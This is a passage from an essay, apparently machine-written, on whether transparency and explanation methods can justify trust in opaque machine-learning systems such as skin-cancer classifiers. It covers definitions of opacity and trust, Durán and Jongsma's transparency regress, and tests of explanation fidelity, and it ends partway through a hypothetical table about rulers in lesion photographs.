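# Can transparency build trust in black-box algorithms without resolving their opacity?

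## What do opacity, transparency, trust and trustworthiness mean?

A black-box algorithm is a computer program whose results people can read but whose workings nobody can follow. Most current examples come from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until its outputs match examples that people have labelled. No one writes down the rule those numbers amount to, and usually no one could. Doctors use such programs to sort photographs of skin, and physicists have considered them for deciding which particle collisions to keep. Philosophers, computer scientists and clinicians disagree about whether there is good reason to believe the results. One common proposal is to make the programs more transparent, so that people can see at least part of how they work. A common reply is that most of their workings would still be hidden. The disagreement is hard to follow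 unless the terms are clear, because "opacity", "transparency", "trust" and "trustworthiness" each have several uses.

### One lesion, one doctor

In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Lynch (2026) gave three programs two photographs of a thin melanoma on a patient's ear. One program was a copy of Inception v3, a convolutional neural network (a type of machine-learning program for images) whose design Google had published in 2015. Lynch had trained it further on public pictures of skin for about twenty minutes, and it correctly classified the lesion as melanoma. The other two, the general-purpose language models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both returned "seborrhoeic keratosis", a harmless warty growth, with the advice that the patient could go home. The melanoma was one of 200 lesions diagnosed by biopsy. The network picked the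 right diagnosis out of six for 125 of them, and the language models did so for 84 and 85. These were hard cases, since even the harmless lesions had worried a clinician enough to cut them out, so the figures don't carry over directly to an ordinary clinic.

Suppose a doctor has the ear in front of her, no biopsy result, and the network's one-word answer on a screen. She can look at the lesion and form her own view, which will often be enough to check the answer, but she cannot say how the network reached it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) asked whether a doctor in almost exactly this situation has sufficient reason to trust the diagnosis. Some patients have no such doctor. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that 18 hospital organisations in the south-east of England now use DERM, a program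 that discharges people with harmless lesions without a dermatologist.

### Opacity

The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of science. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, developed it for simulations, before neural networks had become the main worry. He defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know, at t, every element of the process that matters epistemically, that is, for knowing or justifying the result. Opacity in this sense is a relation between a process, a person and a time, so it is imprecise, though common, to call a program simply opaque. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that writers apply the word sometimes to AI systems and sometimes to the situation of the people who have to deal with them.

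Humphreys illustrates the point with a mathematical proof. One reader may consider a step essential to the justification, while another finds it so trivial that the proof could omit it. Which elements matter therefore depends on the reader, and so does opacity. The same proof can also become less opaque to a student who later sees why line seven follows from line six.

A reader can usually go through a proof line by line, unlike a long computation. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, borrow the term "surveyable" from the philosophy of mathematics for a justification of finite length that someone can check in a finite time, and they use it to restate Humphreys's definition of opacity. A process is opaque to X if X can't access its steps, for example because the machine produces and discards them faster than X can keep up, or if X can't check the steps even with all of them on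 paper.

A program that prints "hello world", Durán and Formanek's example, is not opaque to someone who understands the processor's circuits and writes it in machine code, because she can justify each step of its execution. By contrast, the skin network, Inception v3, carries out about five billion multiplications and additions on a single image. Checking one diagnosis at one operation a second, without a break, would take a person more than 150 years. Humphreys has a stronger term for processes like this, essential epistemic opacity, which means that X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all the relevant elements. According to Durán and Jongsma, if the algorithm were halted at any point, no human could account for its current state, the states that led to it or the ones that would have followed. A thousand people could divide up the arithmetic for one image and finish in two months,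 but none of them would have followed the whole computation, and the doctor would probably learn nothing from their report.

Publishing a neural network's code and all its weights would not remove its opacity. The smallest neural network, the perceptron of the 1950s, is simple enough to read. It multiplies each input by a number, called a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum passes a threshold and 0 if not. Suppose it has two inputs, "irregular border" and "uneven colour", each of them 1 or 0. If both have a weight of 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the output is 1 only when both signs are present, and anyone can see that from the numbers. Inception v3 has more than 20 million weights in many layers, and its inputs are pixel values, so no weight corresponds to "irregular border".

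The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, grants that someone with the image and the weights could trace every unit's response, at least in a smaller network, and so predict the classification. But that person would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, how much each unit contributed, or why a different network might sort the same images differently. People understand the learning procedure but not the procedure it produces. Creel also thinks that Humphreys overstates the importance of speed, because even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet anybody can read the log afterwards. Size and the interactions between steps are real obstacles.

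Humphreys is concerned with steps that a person does not know, while Creel raises the slightly different problem that a person might know every step and still not see what they add up to. Humphreys's definition can probably cover both, since he says that which elements are relevant depends on the kind of process. Whether the network responded to the lesion or to the lighting is surely relevant to the doctor, who could not learn this from any single multiplication.

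The word "opacity" is also used for other things. In a 2016 article that Creel draws on, as do Durán and Jongsma, Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep a program secret. The people who encounter the program may lack the training to read it. Or machine learning itself may be hard to follow, because of its scale and because optimisation over a great many dimensions doesn't match the way people reason. A court order can end secrecy and a programming course can provide the training, but neither would make five billion operations easier to follow.

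The skin-cancer network that Esteva and colleagues published in 2017 was opaque in two of these senses. They used 129,450 images, and *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* reports that the network sorted lesions into three broad classes with 72.1% accuracy, against about 66% for clinicians. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* says that the network had formed its own criteria for melanoma during training, and that outsiders could not reproduce the result because the group had not released its images. Releasing the images would have ended the secrecy but would not have revealed the criteria.

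Ordinary software also has a deliberate kind of opacity. Programmers constantly write code that leaves out details handled by another part of the system. The computer scientists Colburn and Shute call this practice information hiding, and they stress that the details are not neglected, since the program still needs them at a lower level. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that displays blood test results. The person who designs the display doesn't need to know whether the machine represents the haemoglobin value as an integer or as something else, let alone the person who reads it. Durán and Formanek use information hiding to argue that good engineering produces some opacity on purpose, in reply to Julian Newman, who holds that well-built software is not opaque at all.

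If they are right, opacity alone cannot be a reason to disbelieve a result, because otherwise nobody could believe a blood test either. But it ought to matter to the doctor that nobody can look up the network's criterion for melanoma, while someone can look up how the blood-test program stores its numbers.

### Transparency and disclosure

Making a system transparent means making some of its inner workings visible or understandable to people. According to Durán and Jongsma, this is usually done with an additional program, which they call an interpretable predictor and computer scientists more often call an explanation method. Let A be the skin classifier. The additional program P consists of procedures p₁, p₂ and so on, each of which relates features such as the size, shape and colour of a mole to outputs of A such as "melanoma" or "naevus" (an ordinary mole). Since the doctor cannot read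 A, she reads P instead. Durán and Jongsma discuss at length whether P is any less opaque than A.

Creel distinguishes kinds of transparency by what a person comes to know. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that the program as a whole carries out; for the skin network, this would be the rule that leads from picture to diagnosis. Machine learning destroys this kind of transparency, but so can years of additions and repairs to a program. Climate models grow out of sub-models of clouds, oceans and ice, and they accumulate "kludges", local repairs that make the program work but have no basis in theory. After enough of these, nobody can say exactly what algorithm the whole program carries out.

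Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Cosmologists were relying on two standard packages, CLASS and CAMB, when a team implemented the same model in both, compared the results and found coding errors that the field had not known about. Because of information hiding, a scientist who calls someone else's integration routine may get a number back without learning that the routine did something other than what she intended.

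Run transparency is knowledge of one particular execution of a program, including its hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal these errors. Nor would it reveal the fault in a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from the number of past arrests, in a country where the police arrest people of some races more readily than others for the same crime. That fault is in the data, and finding it requires knowing how people collected them. In the ear example, run transparency would include knowing whether the photograph reached the network undamaged. Creel insists that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others.

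She also treats opacity as the lack of transparency. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, object that people tend to think of opacity as all or nothing, whereas transparency comes in degrees, so it is difficult to define one in terms of the other. Humphreys's definition supports their objection, because a single relevant element that X does not know makes a process opaque to X. The doctor could therefore learn enough about the skin network to make it far more transparent to her, and it would still be opaque. If the two words were strict opposites, it would make little sense to ask what transparency can achieve where opacity persists.

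Disclosure means publishing facts about a system's purpose, data, tests, limits and makers. People often call this transparency too, so Durán and Pozzi distinguish the two. A company's readiness to share information with the public is a commitment to openness, but it doesn't reveal how the algorithm works. DERM, the program in the English hospitals, is an example. Anyone can learn from NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* that Skin Analytics makes DERM and that it has a Class III CE mark (the European mark of conformity, here for the highest-risk class of medical device). The same document reports that NICE, the body that advises the health service on what to use, recommends DERM only conditionally, for three years, while more evidence is collected. NICE's leaflet for patients, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025),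 adds that the program is for adults whom a doctor has referred urgently with suspected skin cancer. This information is useful, but it doesn't explain how DERM gets from a photograph to a verdict.

Conversely, a company could give the doctor a coloured map of the pixels that counted most but withhold the error rates. Publishing information can also provide very little transparency of either kind. The doctor could do nothing with twenty million weights on a public website, for example. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal, warns against equating the ability to see a system with the ability to know how it works and to govern it.

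### Trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* defines trust as an attitude we have towards those we hope will be trustworthy, while trustworthiness is a property. In the clinic, trust is the doctor's attitude towards the network, which may or may not be trustworthy. Both trust and trustworthiness depend on the task. People trust a physician to write a prescription but not to repair a car, and a language model that mistakes a melanoma for a wart may be excellent at something else. To be trustworthy, a person must be competent and also willing to do what others are counting on them to do. A network can be competent or incompetent at recognising melanomas, but it can't be willing or unwilling, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine or only rely on it.

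Trust and trustworthiness belong to different parties, so either can occur without the other. A patient who follows the advice of a well-trained and conscientious physician trusts someone who deserves it. But Zholia Alemi's patients trusted a psychiatrist who had practised for more than 20 years without any medical qualification, and whom a court convicted of fraud. Durán and Pozzi think her patients very likely believed she was competent because they didn't know she was unqualified. People also withhold trust where it is deserved. Durán and Pozzi give the example of speakers whom others disbelieve because of prejudice about their sex, race or class, and Creel mentions doctors who don't use diagnostic software because it gives no reasons, even when it demonstrably reduces error. Trust and trustworthiness can also both be absent, as when a dermatologist who has read Lynch's results refuses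 to send a patient home based on the output of a language model that is not trustworthy for this task.

How competent a program must be to deserve reliance depends partly on who is relying on it. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reported a study in which an AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than experts. It might well be reasonable for a trainee, but not her supervisor, to rely on such a model.

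An explanation on the screen may raise the doctor's confidence in the network whether or not the network is reliable, and it does not change the error rate. She needs confidence that is high when the system is reliable and low when it is not. The question is whether seeing part of how the system works can give her that while the rest stays opaque. Durán and Jongsma think it cannot. "At best, transparency contributes to building trust in the algorithms and their outcomes," they write, and they call it a mistake to expect it to overcome opacity altogether. Their reason is that the explaining program may be as opaque as the program it explains. They would rather base belief on evidence of reliability that does not require looking inside the system, a position they call computational reliabilism.

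The concession in their sentence is ambiguous, because to "build trust" could mean to make people trust the network, by whatever means, or to give them a reason to trust it. Experiments on doctors and other users can show whether explanations make people trust the network. Whether explanations also give people a reason to trust it depends partly on whether they are true of the network.

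## When is trust in an algorithm warranted?

Philosophers mostly analyse trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", Katherine Hawley's phrase, which *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) quotes as the widely accepted view. They disagree about what the factor is, and some conclude that nobody can trust an algorithm.

### Reliance plus an extra factor

Hatherley's *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* uses two cases to distinguish trust from reliance. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine and come home at seven every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do the same next Monday. Brendan, who is chronically ill and in more pain than usual, makes an appointment with Dr Smith, his doctor of 15 years, confident that she can help. Both men rely on someone, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts Jane. She would spoil his plan by staying at home with a cold, but she wouldn't wrong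 him, whereas Dr Smith would wrong Brendan if she couldn't be bothered to examine him.

People feel betrayed when someone breaks their trust, but only disappointed when something they rely on lets them down. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives two examples of disappointment, a lift that is out of order and a dog that tears up the couch. He also cites the philosopher Potter's case of an employer who is sexist but behaves decently towards the women who work for him, only because the law could punish him otherwise. Women who know his motive may rely on him without trusting him, so he could disappoint them but not betray them.

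Ryan compares three accounts of trust. All of them include confidence that the other party will do what they are trusted to do, a belief that they are competent to do it, and vulnerability if they don't. On the affective account, which Ryan takes from Baier and Jones, the extra factor is goodwill. My friend keeps my secret because she cares about me, not because she would get into trouble for telling it. On the normative account, the extra factor is a commitment. I think my friend ought to keep the secret, and I may blame her if she doesn't. On the rational account, trust is a calculation of how likely the other party is to do what they are trusted to do, and their motives are irrelevant. Ryan counts it against the rational account that the women in Potter's case would trust their employer after all.

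### Can anyone trust an algorithm?

Ryan argues by elimination that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. People can be confident in an AI system, it can be competent, and they are vulnerable to its mistakes. But some accounts of trust also require goodwill, which AI cannot bear anyone because it has no feelings. Others require that the trusted party can be held responsible for breaking a commitment, which AI cannot be because it is not a moral agent. AI does meet all the conditions of the remaining account, the rational one, but Ryan thinks this account describes only reliance. He cites Onora O'Neill, who observes that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but nobody expects them to agree about whom to trust. People sign peace treaties with those who have broken their word before, though they would often refuse if they judged only by past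 behaviour.

Hatherley reaches the same conclusion about medicine. If a program misdiagnosed a patient who then died, people would blame the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and blaming the program would be misguided. He writes that he is supremely confident the sun will set in the west tomorrow, but that there is no familiar sense in which he trusts it to. A European Commission expert group published guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019, and Hatherley would have preferred the term "reliable AI".

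Ryan and Hatherley both worry about practical consequences as well as words. Ryan fears that if people call a system trustworthy, its makers will find it easier to avoid responsibility for the harm it does. Hatherley expects that doctors will have to defer to programs that are more accurate than they are. Patients would then depend on a program that cannot care about them instead of a doctor who can.

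An argument by elimination works only if its list of candidates is complete. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects to Hatherley that at least one philosophical account of trust allows medical AI to be trustworthy. Others attribute a little agency to the machine. Durán and Pozzi describe an argument of this kind by Starke and colleagues, which starts from the Berlin key, a key that its owner cannot take out of the lock without locking the door. According to the argument, the key is an agent in a weak sense because it makes people lock up, and if a key can be an agent, so can an AI system. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this is the right kind of agency for trust. They seem to be right, since a tenant who finds the door open will blame a neighbour and not the key.

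Sutrop gives a simpler answer, that people who speak of trusting AI really mean trusting the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* likewise treats talk of trusting an AI tool, a car or a laptop as a metaphor for trusting its designers or users. Durán and Pozzi object that the makers of a system that learns cannot always foresee what it will do. Their objection isn't decisive because, as Ryan points out, it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to disclaim responsibility for a crash on the grounds that the vehicle had made its own decision. A more serious difficulty for Sutrop is that a program can be good or bad whether or not its developers are good. The doctor may have every reason to trust the people at a company and still not know whether to believe their program's assessment of an ear.

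Nickel (2022) raises that difficulty in *Trust in medical artificial intelligence*, where he tries to show that clinicians can trust the program itself. In his view, a clinician trusts an application when she is disposed to let it settle an important question because she expects both that it will answer well and that it ought to. Suppose she once used the available data and her own observations to decide whether a frail patient should have an intervention, and now relies largely on a colour-coded risk score. She has given the program some of her discretion, but this would not be trust if she did so only because she had no other option.

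The "ought" comes from the program's purpose, much as a thermometer ought to show the right temperature. Nickel describes the program as the object of a moral obligation that falls on the people who built and deployed it. They owe it to the clinician to make sure that the program fulfils that purpose. She has probably never met them, but Nickel thinks she can still trust them, just as someone stuck at home in quarantine can come to trust whoever delivers parcels to the building without knowing whether it is one person or several.

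Durán and Pozzi object that it is unclear whom or what the clinician trusts. If the developers have the obligation and take the blame, Nickel's clinician appears to trust the developers, as Sutrop says. Nickel deliberately leaves that possibility open. His account adds to Sutrop's by explaining how the obligation arises. Developers who invite a doctor to hand over a decision take on a duty to her that they would not have if they had merely published some code.

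Ferrario and colleagues leave morality out of their account of trust. They think that trusting something means relying on it without checking. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) describes the account's three forms of trust. Simple trust is a disposition to rely on the system without monitoring it. Reflective trust is the belief that the system is trustworthy. Paradigmatic trust combines the two, as when a physician has used a program many times, has learned what kinds of mistakes it makes, and has therefore stopped checking its answers. A colleague who stops checking because the program is easy to use, or because friends spoke well of it, behaves the same way but has much worse grounds for doing so.

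Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should become trust when the checking stops, since people rely on many things they don't monitor. In Hatherley's burglar example, Stan no longer bothers to watch the house after a month of Mondays, so on this theory he now trusts Jane. That probably isn't what people ordinarily mean by trust, but the theory does identify something that matters in a clinic. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, accept the definition and therefore don't want medical schools to teach "calibrated trust" in an algorithm's output. If trust means less checking, they argue, students should instead learn calibrated reliance, which leaves the question open for each patient. Regulatory approval and published accuracy are good grounds for trusting the organisations behind a program, but in their view these don't by themselves justify relying on its result for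 a particular patient.

### What the dispute has to do with transparency

Little of this concerns opacity. The two-input perceptron is completely readable, but it has no goodwill and nobody could sensibly blame it. If Ryan and Hatherley are right, making the skin network just as readable would not make it something people can trust. Whether they are right does not depend on how readable the network is. Sutrop's kind of trust depends on what people know about the makers, so it is a matter for disclosure and institutions.

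Everyone in the dispute agrees that trust requires reliance, and transparency does bear on reliance. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, goes further and holds that trust requires transparency. Nickel disagrees. He says the best reason for a clinician to give a program discretion is that it makes fewer mistakes than she does, and she can have that reason before she has seen any explanation and while the program's workings remain opaque to her. The explanation of an output is therefore different from the reasons for relying on the program. This seems right, and it shows that explanations are not the only possible grounds for reliance, though it doesn't show that they provide no grounds.

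Ferrario and Loi think explanations are useful to a doctor mainly when an output looks suspicious and she wants to decide whether it is an error. But that is a way of monitoring the program, and on their definition monitoring is the opposite of trust, so explanations don't contribute to her trust in the program. They may still make the doctor and the program together more accurate, and a patient could have good reason to trust the pair precisely because the doctor does not trust the program completely. Readers who reject the definition can still accept that a good explanation may well lead a doctor to accept fewer outputs.

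### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by Jacovi and colleagues (2021), gives the most useful account for judging transparency. They take from Hawley the idea that trust involves a commitment, which they call a contract. The contract states what the system is supposed to do. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if she believes it can and accepts the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it really can keep it. Jacovi and colleagues insist on making the contract explicit, because a model can be trustworthy for one contract and not for another. For example, the skin network might be trustworthy for "recognises melanoma in photographs like the ones in the test" but not for "works equally well on every skin colour".

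They call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. They define causation in terms of interventions, so a person's trust is warranted if changing how well the model keeps the contract would change her trust. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. Companies with large budgets tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so the two often go together. But if the model got worse behind the same interface, this user would trust it as much as before, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent.

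Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can earn warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning, just as a doctor is more credible when she cites respectable studies. The user must understand how the model actually reasons, and that reasoning must match her own idea of good reasoning for the task. A layperson therefore cannot gain intrinsic trust in a program for a specialist task, even if it is a small decision tree (a short list of yes-or-no questions), because she does not know what good reasoning about that task would be. A dermatologist using the network does know, but if the explanation she sees is plausible and false, she has not understood the network's actual reasoning, so her trust is not intrinsic either.

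Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, just as patients may trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. It requires a trustworthy evaluation as well as a trustworthy model. Above all, the test cases must resemble those the model will later be used on.

An explanation can be valuable even when the model is poor. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a classifier that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question but whose mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it is right on 45 of 50 photographs taken through a dermatologist's magnifying lens but only 5 of 50 taken with a phone. If an explanation revealed this pattern, the doctor could accept the answers on the lens photographs and reverse those on the phone photographs, and she would be right 90 times out of 100. She wouldn't have more confidence in the model overall, but she would know when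 to trust its answers. Jacovi and colleagues therefore argue that explanation methods should increase trust in systems that deserve it and distrust in those that don't.

Their definition also suggests a test. An experimenter measures how much people trust the system, changes how trustworthy it really is, and then measures their trust again. She could damage the model, improve its predictions or secretly replace it with an oracle that is always right. The more people's trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

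This test is better than asking people whether they trust the system, but it is hard to carry out. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust exists only where the user sees a risk. No hospital would let an experimenter give doctors a damaged melanoma detector to use on real patients, and if the doctors work on old photographs with known diagnoses, nobody is at risk. Paying the doctors for correct answers can give them a small stake, but it is hardly comparable to the risk of missing a cancer.

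The experimenter also has to make the change early enough to affect whatever evidence the user relies on. Suppose a doctor trusts the network because she has read a sound published test of it, and the experimenter then damages it without telling her. Her trust will stay the same until she sees some biopsy results, and a hasty experimenter would conclude that it was unwarranted. But by the definition her trust was warranted, because if the network had been worse from the beginning, the published figures would have been worse and she would have trusted it less.

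Warranted trust can still be excessive. Ferrario and Loi note that a causal link between trustworthiness and trust does not justify any particular level of trust. For example, a doctor might accept 99 of every 100 answers from a system that is right 80 times, and 90 of every 100 after the system is damaged and is right only 60 times. Her trust fell when the system got worse, but it was too high before the damage and even more excessive afterwards. Trust can also be appropriate without being warranted, as *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out. A doctor who trusts a system because she likes its interface may, by luck, trust it about as much as it deserves.

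### Appropriate reliance

What people do with individual outputs therefore matters, as well as what causes their trust. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts the system's output if it is right and rejects it if it is wrong. An invented example shows how much appropriate reliance can differ from the amount of trust. A system answers 100 cases and gets 80 right. One group of users sees only its answers, and a similar group also sees explanations. In this example, rejecting a right output always leads to a wrong decision, and rejecting a wrong output always leads to a right one.

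| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 56 | 64 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 6 | 14 |
| All outputs accepted (of 100) | 62 | 78 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 70 | 70 |

Without explanations, users accept 56 right outputs and reject 14 wrong ones, so they make 70 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 64 right outputs and reject 6 wrong ones, which is also 70 correct decisions. Anyone who measured trust by acceptance would report a large improvement, from 62 to 78, although the users' decisions are no better. Of the 16 additional outputs they accept, 8 are right and 8 are wrong.

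With explanations, the users are much worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. They accept 80% of the right outputs, up from 70%, and 70% of the wrong ones, up from 30%. As a result, 82% of the outputs they accept are right, down from 90%.

The number of correct decisions is also an incomplete measure, because it treats all errors as equally serious. Users who accepted every output without looking would decide correctly 80 times, more often than either group, but would catch none of the system's mistakes. Whether that is a good policy depends on how serious each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong output sends someone home with a melanoma, while rejecting a right one leads at worst to an unnecessary biopsy, the first error is more serious and might count five times as much. The users without explanations make 6 of the more serious errors and 24 of the milder ones, for a weighted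 total of 54. Those with explanations make 14 and 16, for a total of 86. Under this weighting the explanations have done harm, even though both groups in the table made 70 correct decisions.

Acceptance could have risen from 62 to 78 in other ways. If all 16 additional outputs had been right, users would have accepted 72 right outputs and 6 wrong ones and made 86 correct decisions, so the explanations would have worked very well. If users had instead accepted 58 right outputs and all 20 wrong ones, they would have made only 58 correct decisions. Experiments on users must therefore count how many right outputs and how many wrong outputs users accept. The system is right 80 times out of 100 in all these cases, so the rise in trust alone is not evidence about the system.

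## Does explaining a black box only move the opacity elsewhere?

An explanation gives the doctor a reason to trust the skin network only if it describes the network accurately. She cannot check it against the network's five billion operations, so she needs another reason to believe it. Durán and Jongsma doubt that the explanation can provide one. In their view, a doctor who relies on it has replaced one program she cannot follow with another.

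### The transparency regress

Let A again be the skin network and P the explanation method. Suppose P displays a small decision tree next to each verdict. According to the tree, A returns "melanoma" when a lesion is asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm. Durán and Jongsma's argument, in numbered steps, is as follows.

1. The doctor cannot follow A, so her beliefs about how A works come from P.
2. She is justified in those beliefs only if she has reason to think that P represents A correctly.
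3. P's output is not itself such a reason, because a tidy decision tree or an attractive heat map (a picture with the influential pixels coloured in) can be wrong about A.
4. To have such a reason, she would have to know that P is transparent too.
5. P is itself an opaque process.
6. To make P transparent, she would need a further explanation method, and steps 2 to 5 apply to that one as well.

They conclude that transparency does not give enough reason to trust A. The doctor would see an equally tidy tree if P had grouped the cases in a biased way or ignored variables that A depends on. She would think she understood A, and she might be wrong.

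Durán and Jongsma respond in the same way to Burrell, who proposed auditing algorithms and using simpler models that leave out features the classification does not need. They argue that nobody can audit a black-box algorithm step by step, and that auditing its general functions only moves the question to a higher level. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes their argument and applies it to users, who have to rely on one machine-learning system to explain another and may doubt both.

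The last of the six steps is only implicit in the 2021 article, but Durán and Pozzi spell it out and call the result a transparency regress. They also point out that an explanation can be deliberately wrong. COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, could be transparent in ways that suit the company behind it, and a tool that reports on credit decisions could favour the bank. To rule this out, people would need a second explanation method to explain the first, and a third to explain the second.

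Durán and Pozzi see two ways to stop adding methods. People can continue until they reach a method that humans can survey and contest, but by then they will have accumulated so many that the exercise is useless. Or they can accept an earlier method on faith, which leaves them with no good reason to believe it.

A transparent method at the end of a chain justifies the explanation of A only if it makes the method before it transparent, and so on back to the method that explains A. Suppose, for illustration, that each explanation has a 90% chance of being right about the thing it explains, independently of the others. In a chain of five, the chance that all are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

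But Durán and Pozzi accept that transparency is possible in principle, and they object to a chain that ends properly only because it would be too long. Its length depends on P. If people can survey or test P itself, the chain has one link and nobody has to stop at an arbitrary place.

### A true explanation of a wrong answer

Durán and Pozzi have another objection, which would hold even if P were perfect. The doctor may learn for certain that A returned "melanoma" because the lesion was asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm, but this does not establish that the lesion is a melanoma.

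Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) illustrates the point with a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used about 1,850 photographs, of which about 1,120 showed people without convictions. Given one random photograph from each group, the network would rate the one from the criminal group as more criminal about 95% of the time (an AUC of 0.954). When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance. The original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

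Suppose an explanation method correctly reports that the network labelled a man a criminal because of the curvature of his mouth and the distance between his eyes. That explanation gives no good reason to believe he is a criminal. Durán calls it circular to justify an output by citing the functions that produced it. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* similarly argues that a user can scrutinise every part of a directly readable model, such as a small decision tree, and still have no justification for accepting its decision. So opacity does not cause the gap between how an output arose and whether it is correct.

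The example also shows how explanations can help, since learning that a network classifies people as honest by their mouths is an excellent reason not to believe its output. Durán concedes nearly this much in a footnote, saying that a defender of explanation methods could use one to argue that the network did not use whatever is scientifically relevant. But an explanation can support that argument only when combined with what people know about crime, or in the doctor's case about skin. Few defenders of transparency would disagree. Intrinsic trust as Jacovi and colleagues define it, for instance, already depends on the user's own idea of good reasoning.

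Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, distinguish a model's reliability from an explanation's faithfulness, meaning that the explanation reports what produced the output. People test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows that the model works the way the disease works. This matters a great deal to a scientist who hopes to learn about melanoma by studying the network, but less to the doctor. Oh and Jin accept that reliability can justify her in believing a prediction, whether or not anyone can say why it is right.

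### Testing the link between P and A

The claim that P is opaque is doubtful for many explanation methods. LIME, a widely used one, fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate a complex model near a single case. In an example that Durán uses, a program predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME produces a list that anyone can read, with sneezing and headache counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

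Durán and Jongsma could reply that the list is readable but the procedure that produced it is not. That may be true, but it doesn't obviously matter. A person who can test the list against A doesn't need to follow the procedure, just as a person who can try a key in a door doesn't need to know how the key was cut.

Readers of the list still have no assurance that it describes A. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* borrows the philosopher Emily Sullivan's idea that even a minimal model can be opaque if no evidence or background theory links it to what it is supposed to represent. The same applies to a surrogate, which is a model of another model, so the weak point is the link between P and A. The regress starts only because the fourth step assumes that people would have to look inside P to establish that link, when they can test it at least partly from outside.

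The simplest test is to run A and its surrogate on the same photographs and count how often their outputs match. Anyone can check this figure, called the surrogate's fidelity, by comparing the two lists of outputs by hand, so the test does not require another explanation method.

One can also intervene on A by changing one input and observing whether the output changes. Durán and Pozzi describe QII, a method that measures how much each input influences a program's decisions. One program classified a Mr X, aged 23 and born in Vietnam, as having a low income, although he had made $14,000 in capital gains. This was surprising because only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 were reported as having low incomes. The QII report attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his ethnicity or country of origin. Besides asking for an explanation of QII,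 a sceptic who suspects the bank of rigging the report can resubmit Mr X's details with a different country of birth, and then with a different marital status, and see which change affects the answer.

Some critics think explanations must fail any such test. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal the original, making the original unnecessary. This is a good argument against a surrogate meant to replace A on every input, but a statement can be true of A without reproducing it. For example, "Smoothing the border of this lesion changes the output" may be completely true, even though nobody could use it to diagnose a patient.

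Hatherley and colleagues also defend approximate explanations. They point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those experts anyway. They also follow the philosopher Andrés Páez, who notes that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. They would think better of an explanation if it helped a doctor predict how the output would change with the input, and they cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people do this. If the doctor can use P to predict what A will do with a new photograph, P has probably captured something about A. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck, though she may have found only a regularity that holds for photographs of that kind.

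### A ruler in the photograph

A hypothetical case shows how badly the fidelity test can mislead. Dermatologists often place a small ruler beside a lesion that worries them, and large lesions worry them more. Suppose a classifier has learned to return "melanoma" whenever the photograph contains a ruler and "harmless" otherwise. A surrogate fitted to imitate it returns "melanoma" whenever the lesion is wider than 6 mm. Both programs process 100 photographs, and then someone digitally removes the rulers and runs the classifier again.

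| Photograph | Number | Surrogate | Classifier | Classifier, rulers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler, lesion wider than 6 mm | 47 | melanoma | melanoma | harmless |
| Ruler, smaller lesion | 3 | harmless | melanoma | harmless |
| No ruler, lesion wider than 6 mm | 2 | melanoma | harmless | harmless |
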